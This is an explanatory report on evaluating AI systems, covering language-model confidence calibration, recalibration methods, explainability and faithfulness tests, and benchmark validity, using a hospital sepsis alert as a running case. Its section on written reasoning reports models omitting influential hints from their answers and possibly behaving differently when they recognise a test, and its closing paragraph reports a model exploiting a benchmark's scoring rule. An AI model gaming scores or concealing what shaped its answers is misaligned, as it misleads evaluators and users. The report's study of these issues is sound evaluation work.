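Evaluators can measure a model's confidence using the probability it assigns to each token. This works for multiple-choice questions, where a single letter is the whole answer. For longer answers, multiplying the token probabilities gives only the probability of an exact wording. If a model answers "Paris" half the time and "It's Paris" or a full sentence nearly all the rest, no wording has a probability above 50%, even though the model almost always gives the same answer. Many companies also keep the token probabilities private.

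Repeated sampling measures confidence in an answer regardless of how it is worded. Evaluators ask the model the same question ten times and have another model group the answers by meaning. If seven answers mean "Paris", the confidence in that answer is 70%. This takes ten times as much computation, and it measures consistency, so a model that gives the same wrong answer every time gets a confidence of 100%.

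The simplest method is to ask the model to state its confidence as a number. This works with any model, but the number is itself generated text. *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models* (2026) found a well-calibrated signal of accuracy inside the models it examined, but the stated confidence followed a separate, almost unrelated signal. Adjusting the models so that the stated number matched the accuracy signal substantially reduced the calibration error.

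In *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (2025), Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues tested repeated sampling on four sets of questions, using models with 0.5 to 70 billion parameters. Base models, which have only learned to predict text, were well calibrated when they answered in a word or a sentence. Calibration became unreliable after developers tuned the models to follow instructions, or when the models wrote out their reasoning first.

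Nakkiran and colleagues start their explanation from the training of base models. Suppose a model puts 70% of its probability on one answer in cases where that answer is right only 60% of the time. Shifting some probability to other answers would reduce its training loss, so training should remove the gap. But the model can make this correction only if it can predict its own likely answer before writing the first word. When it reasons at length, the answer depends on reasoning it has not yet written. They prove one step of this argument fully and weaker versions of the others, and their experiments fit its predictions.

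Tuning harms some of the three kinds of confidence more than others. *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026), a survey, describes work in which models tuned on human feedback stated confidence scores that were more reliable than their token probabilities. An evaluator therefore has to test the same model, prompt and type of confidence that people will use.

### Recent measurements on language models

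In the preregistered study *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026) asked 11 models how confident they were in their answers to six sets of questions. The models stated 88% confidence on average and were right 79% of the time. They were overconfident on hard questions and often underconfident on easy ones, which the overall averages don't show.

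One of the sets, LifeEval, varies the difficulty precisely. A model is given a person's sex and current age, estimates the person's age at death, and gives the probability that its estimate is within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years. US life tables supply the true probability. For estimates within one year, the models' stated probability averaged 34.2%, but the true figure was 9.6%. Across the whole set, models that reason before answering had an average expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.037, compared with 0.150 for ordinary chat models, although the two groups' estimates were about equally accurate.

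Nakkiran and colleagues, who found that reasoning harms calibration, measured consistency across samples, whereas Michael and colleagues asked for a number, so the two results may not conflict. A model can use written reasoning to work out a sensible number for a life-table question, but this may help less elsewhere. In *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models*, Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026) sampled answers to mathematics problems from three small models. Fewer than 5% of the answers came with a confidence below 0.5, even though many of the answers were wrong.

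They then trained one of the models with a reward based on the Brier score. Its ECE fell, but its confidence became no better at separating right answers from wrong ones. Its accuracy was 39.1% lower on a harder set of problems than on an easier one, but its average confidence was only 9.7% lower. This kind of training reinforces only the confidence values a model already produces, so a model that almost never states 20% gets almost no chance to learn when 20% would be right. Wang and colleagues got better results by first training the model on examples with a wide range of confidence values.

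ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *ConfidenceBench*, gave 15 models 200 private multiple-choice questions. Some were about facts that a model could hardly know, such as the colour of a particular kiosk in Madrid on a particular day. Guessing among four options and stating 25% gives an expected Brier score of 0.1875, and five of the models did worse than that. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview did best at 0.103, and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite did worst at 0.367.

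ffrench-Constant and colleagues treat the Brier score as a measure of calibration and conclude that the most accurate model was not the best calibrated. The evidence for this is thin, because the most accurate model was Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, which tied for the best score to three decimal places. The score also rewards accuracy. A human volunteer with internet access scored 0.105 while answering only 70.5% of the questions correctly, against 82.7% for Gemini, so the volunteer was probably better at recognising which answers were guesses.

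The largest gap comes from research mathematics. Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026), in *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, had ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra list 100 open conjectures that it gave itself at least a 50% chance of settling, and state a probability for each. After removing those that were already solved or badly stated, they had 87 left:

| Stated probability | Conjectures | Mean stated | Share solved |
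|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50–0.59 | 42 | 0.525 | 0.048 |
| 0.60–0.69 | 19 | 0.621 | 0.053 |
| 0.70–0.79 | 17 | 0.724 | 0.176 |
| 0.80–0.89 | 8 | 0.825 | 0.375 |
| 0.90–0.99 | 1 | 0.900 | 0 |

The model solved nine of the conjectures, or 10.3%, although its mean stated probability was 61.7%. The expected calibration error (ECE) is 0.513. The maximum calibration error (MCE) would be 0.90, because of a single conjecture. The Brier score is 0.351, which is worse than the 0.093 that stating 10.3% for every conjecture would have scored. The stated probabilities were still useful for ranking the conjectures, with an area under the ROC curve of 0.714. The model solved 23.5% of the 17 conjectures with a stated probability of at least 75%, compared with 7.1% of the rest, so a mathematician with limited computing time should start with the conjectures that have the highest stated probabilities.

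Part of the overconfidence comes from the study's design. The model kept only conjectures it rated at 50% or more, and such a list will contain many that it happened to overrate. The result therefore does not show how large the error would be for conjectures a mathematician picks, though selection alone is unlikely to explain a gap of 51 points.

### Recalibration and why it needs fresh data

Developers can often correct a model's probabilities without retraining it. The most popular method is temperature scaling. A classifier usually computes a raw score z for each class and converts the scores into probabilities. Temperature scaling divides every score by the same number T before the conversion:

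p_k = exp(z_k / T) / Σ_j exp(z_j / T)

Developers run the model on a calibration set, which is labelled cases it was not trained on, and choose the temperature T that gives the lowest log loss. A T above 1 makes the model less confident. With two classes, T = 2 turns 99% into 91% and 80% into 67%. Changing T doesn't change the order of the classes, so the model's accuracy stays the same. Mattei and Loureiro (2026) prove in *The Well-Tempered Classifier* that no other linear method always preserves the model's answers.

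Guo and colleagues popularised temperature scaling in 2017, when they found that the image classifiers of the time were much worse calibrated than older, less accurate ones. For one network that sorted pictures into 100 classes, temperature scaling cut the ECE from 16.5% to 1.3%. Matrix scaling, a more flexible method, raised it to 25.5% because it had to fit more than 10,000 parameters using only 5,000 images.

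Temperature scaling would not repair the intensive-care model. With two classes, it moves all probabilities either towards 50% or away from it, but every risk this model states has to be lowered. Setting T = 2 would turn the stated 10% into 25%, although the observed rate is 5%. Platt scaling, an older method, can also shift the raw score by a constant. Subtracting 0.62 turns 10%, 40% and 80% into about 6%, 26% and 68%, and the ECE falls from 0.08 to about 0.02.

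That 0.02 is optimistic, because the constant was fitted to the same 1,000 patients. The hospital needs to test the correction on new patients to find out how well it works. Small calibration sets are especially risky. Mattei and Loureiro show that if the model makes no mistakes on the set, the best-fitting temperature is zero, which turns every probability into 0 or 1. A model that is right 95% of the time has a 36% chance of making no mistakes on 20 cases.

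The choice of measure can also make a correction look better than it is. Histogram binning replaces each probability with the observed rate in its bin, which is almost the same quantity the ECE checks probabilities against. When Nixon and colleagues applied it to a classifier of everyday images, the ECE fell from 0.067 to 0.015, but the error measured separately for each class fell only from 0.224 to 0.181.

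The fresh cases should also come from the wards where the hospital will use the model. *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2021) cites evidence that calibration deteriorates when the inputs change, so a correction fitted in intensive care may be wrong on the general wards. Recalibration also changes when the alert fires. A patient whose stated risk was 10% now has one of about 6%, so if the hospital leaves the threshold at 10%, the alert will fire less often and miss more cases. The evaluators would then have to count the alert's errors again.

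## Whether an explanation is true and useful: evaluating explainability

A nurse who sees a 60% risk of sepsis on the screen may want to know why. Many programs therefore show reasons beside the number, such as a high level of lactate, a substance that builds up in the blood when tissues lack oxygen. Evaluators can check whether an explanation is faithful (it matches what the model computes), stable (it stays much the same when the input changes slightly) and useful (its readers make better decisions). One property does not guarantee another. A program that gives high lactate as the reason for every alert is perfectly stable but probably unfaithful, and a faithful list of 200 numbers may not help anyone decide.

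### Reasons the model used and reasons that would do

ISO/IEC TS 6254 (September 2025) and the draft on verification and validation analysis both define explainability in relation to a particular human audience. Evaluators therefore have to name the audience before they can judge an explanation. A developer looking for a fault needs an explanation of the model's inner workings, which would mean little to most patients.

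ISO/IEC also distinguish a rationale, which identifies causes that affected the system's decision, from a justification, which is information that would be enough to choose the decision, whether or not it affected the system. Suppose the sepsis model gives a patient a high risk mainly because a doctor has ordered a blood culture (a test for bacteria in the blood), but the screen lists high lactate and fever. If the patient has both, the list is a good justification but a false rationale. ISO/IEC accept that an explanation for end users may put ease of understanding ahead of faithfulness. That may suit a patient leaflet, but a hospital that wants to know what its alert relies on needs the rationale.

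TS 6254 defines two further properties that evaluators can measure. Behavioural accuracy is how well the outcomes an explanation leads to match the system's actual decisions. Simulatability is people's ability to work out the output in their heads from the stated criteria. To test both, evaluators could show nurses the explanations for fifty admissions and ask them to predict the alert's output for fifty new ones. A high score would not prove faithfulness, because if high lactate and blood-culture orders usually occur together, nurses who believe the wrong rule will still get most of the predictions right.

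### Five common methods

A feature is one piece of the input, such as the patient's temperature or a pixel in an image. The draft on verification and validation analysis names five methods that relate features to outputs:

| Method | Takes in | Gives out |
|---|---|---|
| SHAP | The model, one case and a set of baseline cases | A positive or negative contribution for each feature |
| LIME | The model, one case and many slightly altered copies of it | The weights of a simple linear model that imitates the real one near that case |
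| Saliency map | The model (usually including its internal calculations) and one image | A heat map of the regions that most affect the output |
| Partial dependence plot | The model, a dataset and one feature | A curve of the average output as the feature varies |
| Counterfactual explanation | The model, one case and a different output | A small change to the case that produces that output |

To draw a partial dependence plot for temperature, an analyst sets every patient's temperature to 36°C, averages the model's outputs, and repeats this at 36.5°C, 37°C and so on. The average can hide differences between patients. If a higher temperature raises the predicted risk for half the patients and lowers it equally for the rest, the curve is flat.

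*iFlip* (2026) illustrates counterfactual explanations with a model that labels "The movie was boring" as negative. Replacing "boring" with "great" changes the label to positive. A counterfactual has to flip the model's label, which may differ from the true label.

SHAP uses Shapley values, which come from game theory and divide a joint payoff among players. Suppose a small sepsis model uses only high lactate (A) and a blood-culture order (B). Its output is 0.1 with neither, 0.3 with A alone, 0.2 with B alone and 0.6 with both. The Shapley value of a feature is the average amount it adds over all the orders in which the features could arrive:

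| Order | Added by A | Added by B |
|---|---|---|
| A, then B | 0.3 − 0.1 = 0.2 | 0.6 − 0.3 = 0.3 |
| B, then A | 0.6 − 0.2 = 0.4 | 0.2 − 0.1 = 0.1 |
| Average | 0.3 | 0.2 |

The two values add up to 0.5, the difference between the full output and the output with neither feature. An exact calculation for thirty features would need the output for more than a billion combinations, so programs usually estimate the values from a sample of them. Most models can't run with a feature missing, so SHAP fills the gap with values from the baseline patients and averages the results. Choosing different baseline patients can therefore change the contributions.

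Removing the blood-culture order would lower this patient's output from 0.6 to 0.3, a drop of 0.3. The order's Shapley value is only 0.2 because it averages this drop with the order's smaller effect in a patient without high lactate, so the value is easy to misread. A counterfactual explanation shows more directly what removing each input would do. If the alert fires at 0.25, removing the order leaves the output at 0.3 and the alert still fires, but removing the high lactate lowers the output to 0.2 and stops the alert.

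### Tests of faithfulness

Nobody has a list of correct explanations for a real model, so evaluators test faithfulness indirectly. In a deletion test, they replace the highest-ranked features with neutral values, one after another, and record how far the output falls. They compare this drop with the drop from deleting the same number of features at random. In the small sepsis model, deleting the high lactate lowers the output by 0.4 and deleting the order lowers it by 0.3, which agrees with the SHAP ranking.

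Deletion can mislead in two ways. Blacking out part of an X-ray creates an image unlike any in the training data, so the output may change only because the image is strange. Also, if either of two features is enough for a high output, deleting one changes nothing, even though the model uses both.

Another test changes the model and keeps the input the same. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, replaced a model's trained weights (the adjustable numbers inside it) with random ones, all at once or layer by layer, and compared the saliency maps before and after. The weights contain what the model has learned, so a map that explains the model should change with them. For example, a gradient explanation of the linear function w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ consists of w₁ and w₂. A companion test retrains the model on shuffled labels. According to *Gradient based Feature Attribution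 in Explainable AI* (2024), two popular methods, guided backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM, produced maps that did not depend on the weights or the training data. Such a map can still look convincing if it traces the outlines of objects in the image.

The test is less decisive than it first seemed. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) showed that its results depend on the images. The experimenters built images containing several objects, and trained one model to name a shape and another to name a digit, so they knew which object a good map should highlight. Guided backpropagation passed the test on these images. A method that fails on one set of images may therefore do better on another. A pass shows only that the map depends on the weights, which is a weak requirement.

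Evaluators can also test an explanation method by planting a cue for the model to learn. For the X-ray program, they could add a small mark to every training image that shows a collapsed lung and to no others, train a model, and confirm that adding the mark to a healthy image raises the model's score for collapsed lung. A faithful saliency map should then highlight the mark. Failure to highlight it is strong evidence against the method, but success is weaker evidence in its favour because real cues are often fainter and more spread out.

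### What a contribution leaves open

People often read a positive contribution for lactate as meaning that a higher lactate would raise the risk. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, prove that this reading can be no better than a guess. Their argument has four premises:

1. The method is complete, meaning that the contributions add up to the output for this case minus the average output for the baseline cases.
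2. The method is linear, meaning that if the model just adds up separate functions of each feature, a feature's contribution is what it would be for its own function alone.
3. The feature can vary continuously around its value in this case, and some baseline cases lie outside the range that the user is asking about.
4. The type of model is flexible enough to combine any behaviour inside that range with simple, piecewise linear behaviour outside it.

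SHAP meets the first two premises. So does integrated gradients, a related method that adds up the model's gradients along a path from a baseline input to the real one. Neural networks of reasonable size meet the fourth. So, for any two ways the model might behave inside the range, no rule that uses only the contribution can be guaranteed to tell them apart better than chance. Formally, specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity, where both are the rule's worst-case values over all models of that type.

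An example with one feature shows why. Suppose two models use only lactate, and both give a patient a 30% risk and average 10% over the baseline patients. By completeness, lactate's contribution is then 0.2 in both. Yet a slightly higher lactate would raise this patient's predicted risk in one model and lower it in the other. The models also differ for patients with very different lactate levels, in a way that keeps their averages equal. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that they can always construct such a pair, for any contribution and any local behaviours.

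The theorem would matter less in practice if training rarely produced such pairs, so Bilodeau and colleagues tested trained networks. They trained ten on each of eight standard datasets, five of tables and three of images, then varied single features to see how the output changed. In almost every experiment, SHAP and integrated gradients were close to random guessing at predicting which direction of change would raise the output and whether the feature mattered locally. LIME and plain gradients did much better on some of the tables, but no method clearly beat chance on images. The networks were small by current standards, but these results make it hard to dismiss the theorem as a worst case that never arises.

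Despite the theorem, SHAP still divides the difference from the baseline correctly. The methods also give the right answer for linear models, and a gradient gives the right answer for small enough changes. Instead of relying on an explanation, an evaluator can change the feature and run the model again. In one example from Bilodeau and colleagues, with ten features and a limit on how fast the output can change, about 20,000 runs are enough to detect a model's reliance on the features more than 90% of the time, with no false alarms. The proof does not cover features with only two values, such as whether a doctor has ordered a blood culture, but checking these directly takes only one extra run per patient.

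### Stability

NIST's *Metrology Center*, an online collection of AI measurement methods, includes a metric called average sensitivity, which measures how much an explanation changes on average when the input changes slightly. This differs from diagnostic sensitivity, the share of sepsis cases a model detects. If a 0.1°C rise in a patient's temperature leaves the stated sepsis risk at 60% but switches the main reason from lactate to pulse, the nurse has reason to doubt the explanation. Evaluators should report the change in output alongside the change in explanation, because an unstable explanation may be faithful to an unstable model.

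Explanations can also change when developers retrain the model. Suppose two blood results nearly always rise together and have equal effects on the outcome. For every model that gives more weight to the first, there is an equally accurate one that gives more weight to the second. In simulations for *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026), the ranking of two such features flipped about half the time. The ranking may correctly describe one model, but doctors should not treat it as a finding about sepsis.

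### Whether people decide better

Many developers measure usefulness by asking people whether they like the explanations. In *Lightweight and interpretable edge intelligence AI with intrusion detection*, 11 of 12 cardiologists agreed that SHAP-based reports increased their trust in a program that detects abnormal heartbeats. The survey did not measure whether the reports improved the cardiologists' diagnoses, and more trust is harmful when the program's prediction is wrong.

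A better measure, listed by NIST, is how much people's accuracy on a task changes when they see explanations. Evaluators can give some participants the prediction alone and others the prediction with an explanation. They need to include cases where the prediction is wrong, and count how often participants follow wrong advice (over-reliance) and reject right advice (under-reliance).

*Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026) reports an experiment of this kind. Participants (about 320, judging from the test statistics) made predictions from census or student data with help from an AI. They saw the AI's prediction alone or with one of three written explanations, ranging from neutral to extremely persuasive. The explanations made no significant difference to accuracy, which depended only on the dataset. The explanations did affect how often people followed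 the AI (F(3, 312) = 3.15, p = 0.03), and people followed it significantly more with a neutral explanation than with none. If the extra agreement had been mainly with correct predictions, accuracy should have risen, although an experiment of this size could miss a small gain.

Results elsewhere are mixed. *Explanations are a Means to an End* (2025) reanalysed an experiment on spotting deceptive texts and found that all three kinds of explanation reliably improved people's decisions. *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, a review, describes a study in which explanations helped clinicians accept correct recommendations and reject incorrect ones. The task seems to matter. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), explanations did not help significantly more than the AI's prediction alone in visual puzzles, but explanations by language models gave the best results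 in text-based logic problems.

The evidence behind an AI's answer may be more useful than its explanation. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) reports a fact-checking experiment with 208 people. Those who said they relied heavily on the AI tended to use its explanations, while those who relied on it less tended to use the evidence. This is a correlation, but it suggests that a nurse should be able to open the blood results as well as read the summary.

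Improvement over unaided people is also a low standard. *AutoAnalysis* (2026), a meta-analysis carried out mostly by AI agents, found that people working with AI did worse on average than the better of the two alone, by about a third of a standard deviation (95% interval 0.18 to 0.52). The hospital should therefore compare nurses who see the explained alert against both unaided nurses and the alert alone.

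The order of the conditions can distort a study too. In *Explainable active reinforcement deep learning improves lung cancer detection from CT images*, three radiologists read 912 scans, first without heat maps and then with them. Their accuracy rose from 96.7% to 99.9% and their reading time fell by about a quarter. But they had already seen every scan, so some of the gain may have come from practice. In *The human factor in explainable artificial intelligence*, clinicians estimated the age of a foetus from ultrasound images and waited at least 24 hours between stages. The gap makes it harder to remember particular images, but explanations still always came last. Randomly assigning cases to the two conditions would avoid the problem.

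### Written reasoning by language models

A language model can write out its reasoning before it answers, and readers naturally treat this text as an explanation. To find out whether the text mentions what influenced the answer, evaluators often use a hint test:

1. They ask the model a multiple-choice question and record its answer.
2. They ask again with a hint that points to a different option. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) uses the line "A Stanford professor thinks the answer is", followed by the option.
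3. They keep only the cases in which the model switches to the hinted option.
4. They check whether the reasoning acknowledges the hint.

The hint is another planted cause. Many models' answers vary from run to run, so evaluators should also repeat the question without the hint to see how often the model switches to the hinted option by chance.

*Lie to Me* (2026) gave hints to models from several developers and measured how often their reasoning was faithful, meaning that it mentioned the hint. The rate was 69.7% when Anthropic's Claude Sonnet graded the reasoning and 82.6% with an automatic grader that combined keyword matching with another model. The graders disagreed most, by 43 percentage points, about hints that appealed to the model's tendency to agree with people. An evaluator who reports one of these rates should therefore say who or what did the grading, and have people check a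 sample.

The rate also depends on which text the evaluator reads. Many models produce a long passage of thinking and then a shorter answer for the user. OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B acknowledged hints in 93.0% of its thinking passages but in none of its answers. For DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, the figures were 97.8% and 5.3%. Hospital staff who see only the answers would learn almost nothing about such influences, even if an auditor who read the thinking could find them.

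*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* argues that reasoning can be faithful without naming the hint. A hint might lead a model to think of new arguments for an option, which might then produce the answer. The stated reasoning would be incomplete, but its steps would be real. A 30% omission rate therefore does not mean that 30% of the reasoning is made up. The omission is still a problem for someone checking whether a model gives in to an irrelevant opinion. A model can also mention a hint that had no effect, perhaps because it recognises the question as a test. Evaluators can learn more by altering a step in the reasoning and checking whether the answer changes.

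### Where explanations fit in verification

Explanations are most valuable for finding reliance on an irrelevant cue. If saliency maps from the X-ray program keep highlighting the chest drain, evaluators can measure sensitivity separately for patients with and without a drain, or edit the drain out of some images and run the program again. Analysis can lead to further test cases in this way, as ISO/IEC suggest it should. Even a somewhat unfaithful method can be worth using, because the map only has to suggest a good test. But maps that highlight no irrelevant cue are weak evidence that the program doesn't rely on one.

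The other main use of explanations is to meet a requirement to give reasons. TS 6254 mentions service providers who must show that they comply with the law, and doctors who have to justify their actions to others. Here the explanation is part of the product, so the hospital needs an acceptance criterion for it, such as a minimum share of correct answers when nurses predict the alert's output. The draft on verification and validation analysis doesn't provide one. Its annex on explainability offers about four pages of qualitative guidance, and only for classification models.

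A plausible explanation does not verify the system. Clinicians interviewed for *Prescribing a dose of transparency* liked SHAP charts partly because the charts agreed with their experience. One said of the top-ranked feature, "That matches what I would have guessed at first glance." An explanation that misrepresented the model could match that guess just as well. The lung-cancer study has a similar weakness, because it scored its heat maps by their overlap with tumours that radiologists had outlined. The overlap shows that the maps highlight areas where a radiologist would look, which may not be what the model used. The headings in a March 2025 draft of TS 6254 by ISO/IEC (2025) list confirmation bias, over-interpretation and excessive persuasion among the concerns about explanations.

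Even a faithful and medically sensible explanation covers only one output, so it cannot show whether the system meets the hospital's requirement, which is a rate. *Artificial Intelligence Models for Mortality and Outcome Prediction*, a review of sepsis models for intensive care, found explanations in 64 studies, often citing sensible predictors such as age and lactate. Few of these studies showed that the explanations would change what clinicians do or improve outcomes. Some predictors, such as the dose of a drug that raises blood pressure, may partly reflect treatment that doctors have already started, so an alert that relied on them could come with a medically sensible explanation and still fire too late. If the hospital's screen shows explanations only when the alert fires, staff will not see one for any of the 140 patients it missed.

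## Benchmarks: what a score on a shared set of tasks can verify

The sepsis figures so far describe one alert on one hospital's patients. A buyer choosing among several suppliers would also want to know how their products perform on the same cases. A benchmark allows this comparison by giving every system a fixed set of tasks and a scoring rule. A score means little unless the reader knows the tasks, the scoring rule, the conditions in which the system ran, and which other result to compare it with.

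A benchmark score depends partly on the conditions under which the system was run, and these are the easiest factor to overlook. First Proof (2026), a project that tests AI on research mathematics, gave five systems the same ten problems and 24 hours each. OpenAI's model GPT-6 Astra, working on its own, answered seven correctly for $36. ProofCouncil, a system built around the same model, answered nine correctly for $1,888. An advertisement could present either score as what Astra can do. With only ten problems, the two-point difference could also be luck.

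### Ranking systems and checking one of them

ISO/IEC's technical report TR 42106, *Overview of differentiated benchmarking of AI system quality characteristics* (2026), defines a benchmark as a reference point for comparisons, and benchmarking as comparing things "to each other or against a benchmark". Benchmarking can therefore be used to rank systems by how well they did, or to verify one system by comparing its result with an acceptance criterion.

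Suppose three suppliers run their early-warning programs on a public benchmark with 1,000 cases each of sepsis, heart failure and kidney failure. The programs detect these shares of the cases:

| Program | Sepsis | Heart failure | Kidney failure | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 74% | 95% | 95% | 88% |
| B | 84% | 85% | 86% | 85% |
| C | 78% | 80% | 82% | 80% |

Program A ranks first but fails a requirement to detect at least 80% of sepsis cases. Program B ranks second and meets the requirement, with a lower 95% confidence limit of about 82%. The benchmark would still have ranked one program first if all three had detected fewer than 80% of the cases.

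A model can lead an overall ranking and still be weaker at a particular kind of work. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, combines results from many benchmarks into one number, the Epoch Capabilities Index. Lee reports in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that GPT-6 Astra led the index with 166, ahead of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 at 164. On software engineering alone, Astra scored 164 and Fable 167. A company that wanted help with programming and chose by the overall index would have picked the weaker model for that work.

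Even program B has passed only on the benchmark's patients, who did not come from the hospital's wards. The third premise of the verification argument, that the cases represent the operating population, therefore needs separate support. The hospital could compare its patients with the benchmark's by age, illness and blood test results, or run program B on a few hundred of its own admissions. A benchmark score is enough to verify a requirement only when the requirement concerns the benchmark's own tasks, as when a contract specifies a certain score on a named benchmark.

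### From processor speed to broad suites

Hardware benchmarks come closest to this ideal. EEMBC, an industry consortium, publishes speed tests for the processors inside devices such as cars and appliances. MLPerf measures how long a computer takes to train a model to a set accuracy, and how fast it runs a trained one. IEEE 2937, a standard for AI servers, covers training time, power consumption and the delay before a result. A hospital that plans to run the same model on the same computer can compare these measurements with its own requirements almost directly, but they don't show whether the model's answers are right.

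Other benchmarks measure a single capability. ImageNet tests whether a model can name the main object in a photograph, and SWE-Bench Pro tests whether it can make changes to existing software. Their narrowness makes the scores easier to interpret, but people tend to draw conclusions from them about other tasks, and a good ImageNet score is little evidence that a model can read X-rays.

HELM, a benchmark suite from Stanford University, runs language models on a wide range of tasks under the same conditions and reports several measures for each, including accuracy, calibration and robustness. A buyer can see, for example, whether the most accurate model is also the worst calibrated. The separate scores are more useful than their average, which depends on weights someone else chose.

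### Matching the benchmark to the use

ISO/IEC TR 42106, published in July 2026, is about fitting benchmarks to a system's complexity and context. It compares two systems that estimate people's disposable income. A company might use a simple model's estimates to decide which advertisements to show, while a bank might use a large neural network's estimates to decide on housing loans. A mistake by the bank's system does far more harm. In "differentiated benchmarking", the qualities evaluators measure and the target values depend on such differences.

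The final draft of the ISO/IEC report, which has the same clause headings as the published version, gives an example from driverless cars. Developers often score object detectors by mean average precision (mAP), which averages a detector's precision across object classes. Suppose a detector scores 0.95 on each of nine classes, such as road signs and traffic cones, and 0.50 on pedestrians. Its mAP is 0.905, a high score even though it often misses pedestrians. The main reason is that mAP normally gives every class the same weight, so pedestrians count for only a tenth of the score. The draft attributes the problem to unimportant objects being more common on the road, but how common a class is doesn't normally affect its weight.

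ISO/IEC also find that existing measures mostly concern whether a system performs its function correctly. Hardly any appear to cover reliability, maintainability, usability or security. A hospital could therefore collect a dozen benchmark scores for an alert and still not know how easily an intruder could tamper with it.

ISO/IEC review schemes that sort systems by risk, as a way to decide how much benchmarking each system needs. One, from the German Data Ethics Commission, has five classes, ranging from systems with little or no potential for harm to systems that should be forbidden. ISO/IEC see two weaknesses in such schemes. Analysts tend to underestimate the probability of rare disasters, and a single class describes a system poorly if it is dangerous in several unrelated ways. They prefer "levels of specification", which attach a list of quality characteristics and benchmarks to each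 level of potential harm. This still places each system on one scale of harm, so it may have the second weakness too.

The report applies the idea to three cases: a program that recommends training courses to employees, one that recognises what a user wants, and one that generates care plans for patients. It gives an overview of whether differentiated benchmarking is feasible, but doesn't specify what score a hospital should require.

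### NIST's three stages

The draft NIST AI 800-2 is more practical, though it covers only automated benchmarks for language models and agents. The accompanying notice, NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, recommends these benchmarks particularly to organisations short of time, expertise or resources. Suppose the hospital wants a language model to answer nurses' questions about drug doses.

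*Defining the objective and choosing a benchmark.* The hospital wants to know whether the model gives the dose in the hospital's guidelines for at least 98% of routine questions. A benchmark made from medical licensing exams would be a poor choice because exam questions are usually multiple choice and may concern diagnosis more than dosing. Princeton University argues that accuracy alone is not a sufficient objective and urges NIST to give reliability equal standing. A model could average 98% accuracy and still give a different dose when a nurse repeats a question.

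*Running the benchmark.* In the protocol, the evaluators also specify the instructions the model receives, its spending limit and the tools it may use. These settings should match those used on the ward. If the model can search the guidelines during the evaluation but not when nurses use the model, the score is for a product the hospital won't have.

*Analysing and reporting the results.* The evaluators calculate the uncertainty in the results, which is the subject of NIST's companion report AI 800-3. They also read the wrong answers. A tenfold overdose and a slightly rounded dose each count as one error in the accuracy figure, but a hospital would reject the model because of the first and might ignore the second.

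NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation released the draft on 30 January 2026 and took comments until 31 March. It appears not to have published a final version by early December. NIST asked commenters which of the draft's practices are established and which are only emerging, so an evaluator shouldn't treat all of them as settled.

### Tasks that miss the ability

Moritz Hardt, who has written a new book on benchmarks, considers them fundamentally broken but fixable, according to Quanta Magazine's *He Wants AI Benchmarking To Be a Science, Not a Dark Art* (2026). *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* (Fernandez-Llorca, 2025) reviews about 100 critical studies from the previous decade. Their complaints include biased datasets, poor documentation, commercial pressure to post record scores, and testing text-based models only once and in isolation, even though people use them with other people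 and other software.

The most damaging complaint about using benchmarks for verification is that the tasks may not measure the ability in the benchmark's name, which is a problem of validity. *Measuring what Matters* (2025) reviews 445 language-model benchmarks and examines the ability each is meant to measure, the task, the scoring metric and the claims that people draw from the scores. For example, a benchmark of "reasoning" might consist of word problems in long, complicated sentences. A model could then fail because it misread a sentence, or succeed because it has seen similar problems.

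The review makes eight recommendations. Developers should define the ability they want to measure, measure only that ability, and choose representative tasks. They should also acknowledge the limits of reused datasets, prepare for test data to leak, compare models with proper statistics, study the errors, and justify the link between the score and the ability. These rules are elementary, and the need to state them suggests that many benchmarks don't follow them.

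A buyer can often avoid the problem by not trying to measure the abstract ability. The hospital can collect 500 dose questions its nurses have asked, have two pharmacists write the answers, and use these as its own benchmark, without needing to know whether a model "reasons" well about medicine.

### Faulty tasks and faulty scoring

Answer keys contain mistakes. If 5% of the answers in a key are wrong, an expert who answered every question correctly would score about 95%, and a model that scored 99% would probably have seen the key.

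Programming benchmarks have a similar problem, because automated checks decide whether a change to the software is correct. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* (2026) describes an audit of SWE-Bench Pro, a popular coding benchmark, and estimates that about 30% of its tasks are broken. The effect on scores depends on how they are broken. If the faulty tasks reject every correct solution, a perfect system scores 70%, and one that scores 63% has solved nine tenths of the sound tasks. If they accept any solution, a system that solves none of the sound tasks still scores 30%.

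The remedy is to audit the benchmark itself. OpenAI used AI agents under human supervision to review this one, and human annotators checked it separately. But OpenAI also sells models that compete on this benchmark, so independent audits would be more credible. Epoch AI began a series of these, called Benchmark Reviews, in October 2026 (Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). In a batch of eight reviews later that month, it graded one benchmark as verified and three as flawed (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). The other four had published too little information for a verdict. Eight benchmarks are too few, and perhaps too unusual, to estimate how common flaws are, but a buyer should ask whether anyone has audited the benchmark that a supplier quotes.

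A system can also exploit the scoring rule. Stewart mentions that GPT-6 Astra found a creative way to break one of Epoch's benchmarks, which is based on a board game. An evaluator who looks only at the final score may mistake such a trick for skill.

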